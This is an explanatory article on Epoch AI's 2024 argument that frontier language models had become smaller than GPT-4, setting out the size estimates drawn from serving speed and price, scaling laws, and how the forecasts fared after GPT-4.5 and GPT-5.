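# Epoch AI's 2024 claim that frontier language models had shrunk, and how it fared after GPT-4.5

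## What Epoch AI claimed in December 2024

On 13 December 2024 Ege Erdil, then a senior researcher at Epoch AI, argued that the leading AI language models had become roughly ten times smaller than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Until then each generation of frontier models, the most capable of their day, had been far larger than the last. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) also forecast that the shrinking was about to end, so the much bigger GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, does not plainly refute it.

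Epoch AI is a nonprofit that began work in 2022. Its mission, according to *What is Epoch?* (Epoch AI, 2025), is to improve society's understanding of where AI is heading. Erdil's article was the second issue of its weekly newsletter, Gradient Updates, which *Announcing Gradient Updates* (Erdil, 2024) described as less formal than a full paper. According to the notice on Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* page, the posts "reflect the views of their authors" and are not necessarily endorsed by the organisation. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* nevertheless presented the figures as new research from Epoch AI, and reported the forecasts without the probabilities Erdil had given.

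### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A language model consists mostly of parameters, numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's predictions of text. The model's size is its number of parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. It therefore has two sizes, its total number of parameters and the smaller number of active parameters that it uses for any one token.

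Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. A simple rule ties it to size and data:

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

The six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which counts the operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Passing a token forward through the model takes two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. The mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V3 shows why the rule needs active parameters. It has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With active parameters, the rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3.4 × 10²⁴ in Epoch AI's table of training runs. Total parameters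 would give a figure about eighteen times as high.

### The size figures and where they come from

The following is Erdil's history of frontier model sizes, plus one open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) that the article also cites.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | Published by OpenAI |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | Published by OpenAI |
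| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | Leak, never confirmed by OpenAI |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | Published by Meta |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | about 200 billion | Erdil's estimate |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | about 400 billion | Erdil's estimate |

Published papers confirm the early parameter counts. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) lists a model with 117 million parameters as equivalent to the original GPT, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives GPT-3's count as 175 billion in its abstract. Parameter counts therefore grew by a factor of about 1,500 in two years, which Erdil rounded to 1,000.

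The public record stops at GPT-4, because OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. The figure of 1.8 trillion comes from a report by the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023). The free part of the report gives the model's size only as "larger than 1 trillion" parameters. Details from the paid part soon leaked onto Twitter, and The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) summarised them: about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which handle each token. The numbers are at least consistent, since 16 times 111 billion is 1.78 trillion, but OpenAI has never confirmed them, and the whole comparison depends on them.

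No sizes had leaked for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Erdil inferred them from how fast the companies served the models and what they charged. Erdil allowed that the GPT-4o figure "could easily be off by a factor of 2", which gives a range of 100 to 400 billion parameters, or between 4.5 and 18 times smaller than GPT-4. "An order of magnitude" is a fair description of that difference. It overstates the difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since Erdil's figure, which Erdil called a guess, would make that model 4.5 times smaller than GPT-4.

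Open-weight models were stronger evidence for the argument, because their sizes are public. The best two at the time were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, according to an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. Both scored above the original GPT-4, so a developer could by then beat GPT-4 with a far smaller model. The only evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so was the speed and price of their models.

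The drop is also measured in total parameters rather than active ones, which are those used for each token. In a follow-up issue that Epoch AI published a week later, Erdil put GPT-4's active parameters at about 275 billion: two experts, plus some 55 billion parameters that every token uses. Llama 3.1 405B is dense, so all of its 405 billion parameters are active, and it does about 50% more arithmetic per token than GPT-4 did. Measured by active parameters, the largest models of late 2024 had hardly shrunk. Erdil defended using total parameters, arguing that they matter more than active ones to the cost of generating text quickly.

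The reversal looks even larger when compared with the earlier trend. Model sizes had grown tenfold in the 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. If that pace had continued for another 21 months, models would have reached nearly 8 trillion parameters by December 2024 (Erdil wrote "close to 10 trillion"), about 40 times the estimate for GPT-4o.

### Why the models shrank

Erdil gave four causes. The oldest is a correction to the theory of how to divide training compute between model size and data. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many trial runs, that predict which split gives the lowest loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.27,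 which implied that most of any added compute should go into a bigger model.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and came to a different answer. One of their three methods fits the loss L to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

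Here E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little data. The N that minimizes loss for a given compute budget, 6ND, grows as compute to the power β/(α+β). α and β turn out to be nearly equal, so this power is close to one half, as is the corresponding power for D. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as many tokens, whereas Kaplan and colleagues' results implied a model 5.5 times larger trained on 1.8 times as many. It also follows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters, about 20 to 1, hardly changes with the budget, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives this step by step.

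Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues' use of a single learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the steps in which training adjusts the parameters) for runs of every length. This made short runs look worse than they needed to and skewed the result towards big models. To test their own law, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, against Gopher's 60.0%.

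Under the Chinchilla law, a dense model with a trillion parameters is unlikely to be the best use of any training budget below about 10²⁶ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the law largely explains why nobody was releasing dense models of that size in 2024. It is less clear how much of the fall in model size after GPT-4 the law explains, because the Chinchilla paper came out a year before GPT-4 and OpenAI has not disclosed which recipe it followed.

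The second cause was demand. Both scaling laws minimise the cost of training and leave out the cost of inference, which is running the finished model to answer requests. That was reasonable while few people used the models. Erdil argued that after ChatGPT and GPT-4 drew many users, inference became a large or even dominant part of the total cost. This made it cheaper overall to overtrain, meaning to train a smaller model on more tokens than is optimal under the scaling laws.

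Chinchilla illustrates the trade-off. Training its 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens took 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. With the same compute, a developer could train a model with half the parameters, 35 billion, on twice the tokens, 2.8 trillion. That raises the ratio from 20 tokens per parameter to 80. The smaller model would be somewhat worse, since 20 was the optimum, though more training could make up some of the loss. But it would need only 70 billion operations for each token it processes in use, instead of 140 billion. A model uses two operations per parameter for each token in use and six for each token in training, so running it takes more compute than training it did once it has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For Chinchilla that would be 4.2 trillion tokens, which a popular service can process quickly.

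Meta's open-weight Llama models followed this path. Llama 2 70B trained on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion, so training compute rose about 7.5-fold with no change in model size. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that, across open-weight models, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Patel and Wong had argued in July 2023 that inference already cost several times as much as training and that any model meant for wide use should train well past the Chinchilla point.

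Demand also favours distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. In the simplest version, the small model learns from text the large one writes. More involved versions use the large model's internal states, or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. Erdil thought it likely that both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were distilled, but was apparently wrong about Sonnet. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that no larger or more expensive model was involved in Sonnet's training. Amodei also called Sonnet "a mid-sized model", which is consistent with Erdil's view of its size but doesn't specify a number.

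The third cause is test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering, usually to write a long chain of reasoning before its reply. A model used to be fast enough if it kept up with a human reader. But if it writes ten tokens of hidden reasoning for each token the user sees, a 500-token reply requires 5,500 tokens of output, which take 110 seconds at 50 tokens per second and 37 seconds at 150. Small models generate tokens faster and more cheaply, so a laboratory that plans to rely on reasoning has a motive to shrink its models. This explanation is weaker for the two models at the centre of the article, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because both came out before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. It would apply to them only if the laboratories were planning ahead.

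The last cause Erdil gave was synthetic data, which is text that a model generates for use in training. Generating it lets developers use more compute without adding parameters. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters writes ten candidate solutions to a problem and the developer keeps the best. Each token kept has taken 1.4 trillion operations to produce, over three times as many as it takes to train a model of the same size on that token. The compute used per token can therefore rise while the ratio of tokens to parameters stays at the Chinchilla value. Erdil compared this to AlphaGo, the Go program that learned from games it had played against itself.

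### Why the shrinking should stop, and two forecasts

Erdil expected none of these causes to keep shrinking models for long. Laboratories can switch from the Kaplan law to the Chinchilla law only once. The surge in demand after GPT-4 was probably faster than any to come in the near future. Reasoning and synthetic data could still reduce sizes somewhat, since not every laboratory had fully adopted them, but there are likely limits to what a very small model can do, however good its training data. Better hardware favors larger models by making them cheaper to run. Erdil also expected a large model to make better use of a generous inference budget than a small model given the same budget, because the small one may become incoherent over a long chain of reasoning or miss patterns needed to solve a hard problem.

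Erdil also estimated that the hardware of the time could serve a model up to fifty times the size of GPT-4, with around 100 trillion parameters, at about $3,000 per million output tokens. That price begins to approach the cost of hiring a person for the task. Erdil explicitly speculated that models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters with plenty of test-time compute would win out over models that large.

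The article closes with two forecasts. Erdil gave about an 80% chance that "most next generation models", probably due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Erdil also gave about a 60% chance that frontier model sizes would grow less than tenfold in the three years after those models first appeared, a slower pace than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. That left about 40% for growth of tenfold or more, so Erdil thought a return to the old trend was quite possible.

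Both forecasts state their probabilities more precisely than their terms. Erdil named GPT-5 and Claude 4 (or Claude 3.5 Opus) as the next generation, but gave no rule for deciding what else belongs to it. GPT-4.5 fits well by release date but poorly by name. "Most" could mean most models, in which case the cheap, small versions that laboratories release beside their flagships might count against the forecast, or it could mean that most laboratories would have at least one model above the threshold. The first half of 2025 reads as an expected date, perhaps not a deadline. The threshold is the unconfirmed 1.8 trillion parameters of GPT-4. Elsewhere in the article, Erdil expected the new models to "return to or slightly exceed" GPT-4's size, but a model that only returned to that size would fail the forecast.

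The second forecast does not specify whether it refers to the size of the largest frontier model or of a typical one. Its three-year period starts when the new generation arrives, so if that generation arrived on time, the period ends in the first half of 2028.

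## Estimating model size from serving speed and price

Erdil estimated the sizes of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from their serving speed and price, using an unpublished Epoch AI model of serving costs. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) later described a similar model in full, so outsiders can now check much of the reasoning.

### Why bigger models are slower or dearer to run

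A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory and do about two arithmetic operations per parameter. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the pace. For a dense model on a single chip,

$$\text{time per token} = \max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

where N is the number of parameters, p the bytes that each one takes up, B the bytes the chip can read per second, C the operations it can do per second, and b the batch size, meaning the number of requests it handles together. Both terms grow in proportion to N. Only the arithmetic grows with b, because one reading of the parameters serves every request in the batch.

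Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, has 8 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, it fills 16 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, reads 3.3 terabytes per second, so reading the whole model once takes about 5 milliseconds, which limits each user to roughly 200 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one user takes only 16 microseconds, which leaves most of the chip idle. With about 300 requests in the batch, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, so the chip can serve 300 users at the same speed and total cost as one. Any larger batch slows everyone down without making tokens cheaper.

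A provider can serve a model faster by splitting it over several chips, so that each chip reads only a share of the parameters. But the chips then have to combine their partial results about four times per layer, and each exchange takes longer as more chips are added. Beyond a certain number of chips, the added delay outweighs the time saved, so every model has a top speed, however much the provider spends. In a simple version of Erdil's model of serving speed, Llama 3 8B reaches 966 tokens per second on 11 chips, while GPT-4, with the architecture that leaked in 2023, reaches 56 on 173 chips.

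This leads to the rule of thumb that a dense model's speed falls with the square root of its size, so a model four times as large runs half as fast. Starting from Llama 3 8B at 400 tokens per second, the rule predicts 135 tokens per second for a model with 70 billion parameters and 56 for one with 405 billion. According to Erdil, the leading hosts on Nvidia chips achieved about these speeds.

A provider can serve a model cheaply but slowly by running large batches on few chips. Smaller batches on more chips are faster, up to a limit, partly because the chips have less data to exchange, but they cost more. Each model therefore has a curve of speed against cost, and the provider picks a point on it. The table gives the points from Erdil's model for customers who value speed highly, assuming H100s cost $2 an hour.

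| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens per second per user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 107 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 61 | $1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 116 | $1.10 |
| GPT-4 (leaked architecture) | 1.8 trillion | about 275 billion | 61 | $4.53 |

Erdil estimates that GPT-4 costs over three times as much to run as Llama 3.1 405B at the same speed, although it has fewer active parameters. Part of the gap comes from assuming two bytes per parameter for GPT-4 and one for the others. The rest comes from batching, because different requests in a batch use different experts and the chips have to read every expert in use. GPT-4 reportedly uses 2 of its 16 experts for each token, so if requests spread evenly, a batch of only 20 uses about 93% of them. Active parameters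 determine the amount of arithmetic, but with large batches the chips read nearly all the parameters, which is why Erdil stated the shrinkage in total parameters.

### The estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In late 2024 OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. Its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, down from $60 for the original GPT-4. A provider can serve the same model faster at a higher price or slower at a lower one. GPT-4o was both faster and cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo, so it was probably a smaller model.

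To find out how much smaller, Erdil plotted curves for GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it on Nvidia's H200, a newer chip, at $3 an hour. At that rate, $10 pays for 12,000 seconds of one chip's time, so each chip has to produce at least 83 tokens per second across all its users to break even. OpenAI presumably wanted a profit too, and it was giving each user over 100 tokens per second. Erdil judged that a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size could be served at that speed and price. An eighth of 1.8 trillion is 225 billion, which Erdil rounded to "around 200 billion", give or take a factor of 2. Erdil did not state the assumed markup in the article.

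The square-root rule gives a rough check on Erdil's estimate. GPT-4o was between 1.8 and 2.7 times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo, which would make it 3.3 to 7.4 times smaller. If GPT-4 Turbo was as large as GPT-4 (OpenAI has never disclosed this), GPT-4o would have between 240 and 550 billion parameters, somewhat more than Erdil estimated. The top speed is stronger evidence because it does not depend on OpenAI's profit margin. In the full 2025 model, GPT-4 reaches at most 106 tokens per second, and only with 460 chips working on one request at a time, which no company would sell for $10 per million tokens. Unless OpenAI had much better serving methods than Erdil assumed, GPT-4o was not just GPT-4 at a lower price.

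The case for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is much weaker. Anthropic served it at about 60 tokens per second for $15 per million output tokens, and Erdil conceded that a very well optimised system might run the original GPT-4 at that speed and price and break even. The estimate of 400 billion parameters therefore depended on assuming a large markup. The 2025 model weakens the case further, since in it GPT-4 runs at 61 tokens per second at a cost of $4.53 per million output tokens. At that cost, a Sonnet as large as GPT-4 would have left Anthropic a gross margin of 70%, or 55% with chips at $3 an hour. Such margins are plausible, since SemiAnalysis' *OpenAI Is Doomed* estimated that the Chinese company DeepSeek could earn 70% or more on a model with 236 billion parameters if its servers were always full.

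Erdil's other clue was that Sonnet slowed down little when given 100,000 tokens of input. A model stores intermediate results for every earlier token and rereads them for each new one, so long inputs slow it down. But the size of this store depends heavily on the model's design. DeepSeek-V3 has more than five times as many parameters as Mistral Large 2, yet it needs about 60 kilobytes per token, compared with Mistral's roughly 360.

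Anthropic's own statements are better evidence that Sonnet was not huge. In its launch announcement, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Anthropic promised to release Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest of the family's three sizes, later that year. Amodei later put the cost of training Sonnet at "a few $10M's". If that means $30 million, spent on H100s at $2 an hour and running at 40% of their peak, it would buy about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the Chinchilla law, that is the right amount for a dense model with about 420 billion parameters. If Anthropic trained Sonnet on more data than the law recommends, the model would be smaller. The 420 billion figure is close to Erdil's, but it limits only the active parameters, so a mixture-of-experts Sonnet could have had far more in total.

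Small open-weight models have beaten GPT-4, so GPT-4o could plausibly be small, but OpenAI could have used the same training advances to make a large model even better.

### How closely speed and price determine size

Open-weight models allow a direct test of the method, because their sizes are known and anyone may host them. *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, compares hosts' prices in December 2024 and January 2025. Size predicted price well. For dense models, the cheapest host charged about 3 cents per million tokens plus 2 cents for every ten billion parameters, based on a weighted average of three input tokens to one output token.

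Prices for the same model, however, often differed tenfold. Hosts charged between $0.90 and $9.50 for Llama 3.1 405B, with a median of about $3.50. MIRI's formula gives 4.7 trillion parameters at the highest price, nearly twelve times the true number, and 1.7 trillion at the median. For closed models the formula therefore gives only a ceiling, the largest dense model that a company could sell at that price without a loss. MIRI's ceilings are 2 trillion parameters for GPT-4o, ten times Erdil's estimate, and 2.8 trillion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, seven times Erdil's estimate.

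Part of the price spread reflects speed, as Erdil's curves predict. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares competing hosts of six open-weight models on the same test questions. Prices differed by a factor of up to 8.8 for Llama 3.1 8B and five to six for Llama 3.3 70B. More expensive hosts tended to respond faster in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median rank correlation of −0.61 between price and response time. Using speed and price together, as Erdil did, should therefore work better than price alone. But the correlation is loose, and response times for the same model on the same task differed by a factor of up to 68.

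Hosts also do not set prices by cost alone. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that many list prices in late 2025 clustered near the developer's official price, and that prices could differ considerably between models with similar numbers of active parameters. Margins are even harder to guess at OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no rival hosts undercutting them on the same model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models were 90% cheaper than closed ones of similar ability. The price gap alone does not show whether closed models are larger or their makers charge more for the same size.

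Comparing OpenAI's models only with each other avoids the problem if the company's markup stayed the same, but it may have changed. MIRI's estimates of the markup on GPT-4 at launch range from 2 to 18 times the cost of serving it, depending on which hosts supply the cost figures. Even GPT-4o's price varied. Thompson (2024), an independent AI analyst, listed it at $15 per million output tokens in September, and a few months later Erdil quoted $10 for the November version.

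Serving methods are another unknown. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, without changing output quality. In Erdil's 2025 model, this takes Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second and raises the cost only from $6.54 to $7.33. An observer unaware of this who applied the square-root rule would think the model had become four times smaller. Storing parameters less precisely also increases speed without changing their number. Going from 16 bits to 4 takes Llama 3 70B from 83 tokens per second at $0.70 to 122 at $0.23. If OpenAI adopted both methods between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, they could account for much of the difference in speed and price.

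Traffic also affects the cost of serving a model, because users in a fuller batch share each read of the parameters. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhuang and colleagues in which the cost fell by a factor of 2.6 when simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48. A popular service like ChatGPT can fill its batches more easily than a small host.

The biggest weakness in the GPT-4o estimate is probably the uncertain ratio of total to active parameters. Erdil compared GPT-4o with smaller versions of GPT-4, but OpenAI could have changed the design to use a smaller share of the parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 does this, and in Erdil's 2025 model it runs at 116 tokens per second for $1.10. That speed is within GPT-4o's range, and the price is about a ninth of GPT-4o's. Yet DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, well above Erdil's upper limit of 400 billion. It came out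 seven months after GPT-4o and has efficiencies that OpenAI may not have had in early 2024, but speed and price alone cannot rule out a GPT-4o of that size. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) reused the range of 100 to 400 billion and called GPT-4o "most likely" a mixture-of-experts model. It assumed four total parameters for each active one, but noted that the ratio in known models ranges from 3.6 to almost 20.

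### The figures in Microsoft's MEDEC paper

Two weeks after Erdil's article, a medical paper seemed to confirm the GPT-4o estimate. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim et al., 2024) tested how well language models find errors in clinical notes, and listed the models' approximate sizes: 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o, 175 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1.76 trillion for GPT-4 and 8 billion for GPT-4o-mini. Several of the researchers worked at Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing power, so some readers thought the list came from inside knowledge. The blogger Kellogg (2025) wrote that it "seems like an incidental information leak".

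Ben Abacha and colleagues state in the paper that they took the sizes "from public articles only" and cannot vouch for them, and a footnote lists five web pages as sources. One is the page on which Thompson listed OpenAI's prices. It includes a discussion, based on those prices, of what would follow "If GPT-4o is 200B Dense", and a warning that the available data do not support any firm conclusion. The match with Erdil's number therefore adds little evidence, since both numbers trace back to guesses from public information such as OpenAI's price list. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the MEDEC figure is less than half of Erdil's.

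Repetition has nevertheless made the number look more certain. A later page by Thompson lists GPT-4o at 200 billion parameters, without a qualifier, in the same table as two open-weight OpenAI models whose sizes are public.

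## GPT-4.5, later releases and what Epoch AI said next

In late February 2025, Erdil made a numerical forecast about the next generation of models in *AI progress is about to speed up*, another issue of Epoch AI's newsletter. Erdil described Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released that month, as the only new-generation model so far, and wrote that ten months were left in the year. The forecast was therefore not based on GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on 27 February.

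Erdil expected a typical new model to train on around 100,000 H100 chips, using about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than ten times as much as GPT-4. It would have perhaps ten times as many total parameters as GPT-4o, cost two to three times as much per token and generate text at about half the speed. Ten times Erdil's estimate for GPT-4o is 2 trillion parameters, slightly more than GPT-4's leaked 1.8 trillion. Erdil's estimate could be off by a factor of 2, so the new models might have had anywhere from 1 to 4 trillion.

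Erdil also gave reasons for the pause since GPT-4 that were unrelated to the best size for a model. A cluster of chips costs about ten times as much as one training run on it, so a $300 million run requires at least $3 billion up front. Models may have stayed small partly because companies did not yet have the chips to train bigger ones. Companies also gain by waiting, because better algorithms let them train better models on the same chips. At the fast end of Epoch AI's estimates, efficiency doubles every five months, so 17 months of research improves models as much as a tenfold increase in compute.

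### Price, reception and withdrawal

OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, according to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. The output price was 15 times GPT-4o's $10 and 2.5 times the $60 OpenAI charged for the original GPT-4 two years earlier. Erdil's forecast had implied an output price of $20 to $30.

Price is weak evidence of size, and OpenAI may have set GPT-4.5's price high partly to ration scarce chips. Weights & Biases, which makes software for AI developers, noted that developers had only limited access to GPT-4.5 through OpenAI's API, the paid interface for using its models in other software. But hardware and serving methods had improved since 2023, so a price well above GPT-4's at least suggests that GPT-4.5 was harder to serve.

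For that price, users got improvements that were hard to see. OpenAI stressed fewer hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and better emotional intelligence. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* that both are valuable but hard to judge by trying the model. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, gave an outsider's reading of OpenAI's view in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published by the newsletter Transformer. He said OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and that from the company's point of view "this is a big disaster".

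The comparison was also awkward because GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model. Fortune (2025) explained at the launch that developers make a reasoning model by taking an ordinary pretrained model and using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to teach it to work through problems in steps. GPT-4.5 had a much larger pretraining stage but lacked this reasoning training. In April 2025, OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-4.1 and announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API that July.

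GPT-4.5's pretraining seems to have worked. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models by their pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Later reinforcement learning does not affect this loss, and lower is better. According to the table in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876, against 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.902 for o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. On an index of overall capability, GPT-4.5 scored 137, ahead of GPT-4o's 127 but well behind o3's 149. GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, which suggests that OpenAI built o3 on a base about as good as GPT-4o, and that reinforcement learning then improved capability more than GPT-4.5's extra pretraining had.

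### How much compute GPT-4.5 took

OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute, but the hardware allows an estimate:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The estimate was made for an analysis of OpenAI's spending and relied partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision. The table uses an assumed utilisation of 40%, meaning that the run achieved 40% of the chips' peak speed, and Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.

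| Case | H100 chips | Days | Training compute | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40,000 | 90 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6 |
| Middle (geometric mean) | 63,000 | 122 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 13 |
| High | 100,000 | 165 | 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 27 |

The lowest and highest cases are less likely than they look, since each requires both ranges to be at the same extreme. Utilisation could have been below 40%. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company had to spread the run over several clusters because no single one had enough compute. At 30% utilisation, every figure falls by a quarter, but the low case is still more than four times GPT-4's compute. The middle case is close to the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Erdil had forecast.

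Epoch AI also published a much lower estimate for GPT-4.5 in its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The figure there is 6.4 × 10²⁵, three times GPT-4, and is labeled low-precision. Epoch AI does not explain this entry, but for models without published details it often worked backwards from benchmark scores. That method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models of known compute, and it would underestimate the compute of a model that scored poorly for its compute, as GPT-4.5 seems to have done. In the spending analysis, Epoch AI wrote that it had better evidence about GPT-4.5's chips and training time than about its FLOP, so the higher estimate deserves more weight.

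The same list gives estimates of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 and 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. The second figure is marked as speculative. All three models therefore probably used several times as much compute as GPT-4.

### Why compute does not fix size

A developer can use a tenfold increase in compute to add parameters, train on more tokens, or both. The Chinchilla law recommends increasing both equally, by about 3.2 times each. Scaled this way, GPT-4's leaked design would have about 870 billion active parameters and, with the same share active, 5.7 trillion in total. A developer could instead keep the parameter count the same and train on ten times as much text, much as Meta did between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B.

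Lambert guessed that GPT-4.5 had 5 to 7 trillion total parameters and about 600 billion active ones. The guess assumed that a tenfold rise in compute meant five times the parameters and twice the data, and Lambert wrote that it was not based on any released numbers. It doesn't quite match the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, since five times that is 9 trillion. A range of 5 to 7 trillion is three to four times GPT-4's size, close to what the tenfold rise would give if parameters and data grew equally. Weights & Biases suggested 5 to 10 trillion by extending the growth from GPT-1 to GPT-4, but added that OpenAI might have relied on more efficient training instead.

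Neither guess is a measurement, and Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5 cover chips, cost and compute, not parameters. GPT-4.5 was clearly bigger than GPT-4o. It was probably bigger than GPT-4 too, given its price and compute, but nobody outside OpenAI has shown by how much.

### Why GPT-5 used less

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Each earlier numbered GPT had taken about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (26 September 2025).

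The explanation is that an extra dollar spent on post-training began to improve models more than an extra dollar spent on pretraining. Until 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, the later stages that shape behaviour and reasoning. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining, and far cheaper. Epoch AI estimated that these methods let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer cuts pretraining from $200 million to $20 million and keeps post-training at $2 million. Epoch AI warned that the tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies by benchmark.

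According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 because it didn't have enough time. Post-training needs many experiments and carefully made data, and each experiment is slower and more expensive on a large model, because the model must attempt the training tasks repeatedly. Meanwhile, Anthropic was ahead at coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI thought GPT-4.5 had probably begun as an attempt at GPT-5.

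In his 2024 article, Erdil gave demand for inference as a leading cause of the shrinking. Epoch AI's 2025 account moved it to a footnote, where Epoch AI said that OpenAI may have wanted a model that was cheaper to run, but that it was unclear how much this mattered. Epoch AI reasoned that if OpenAI was worried about serving costs, it could have trained a large model and distilled it into a small one.

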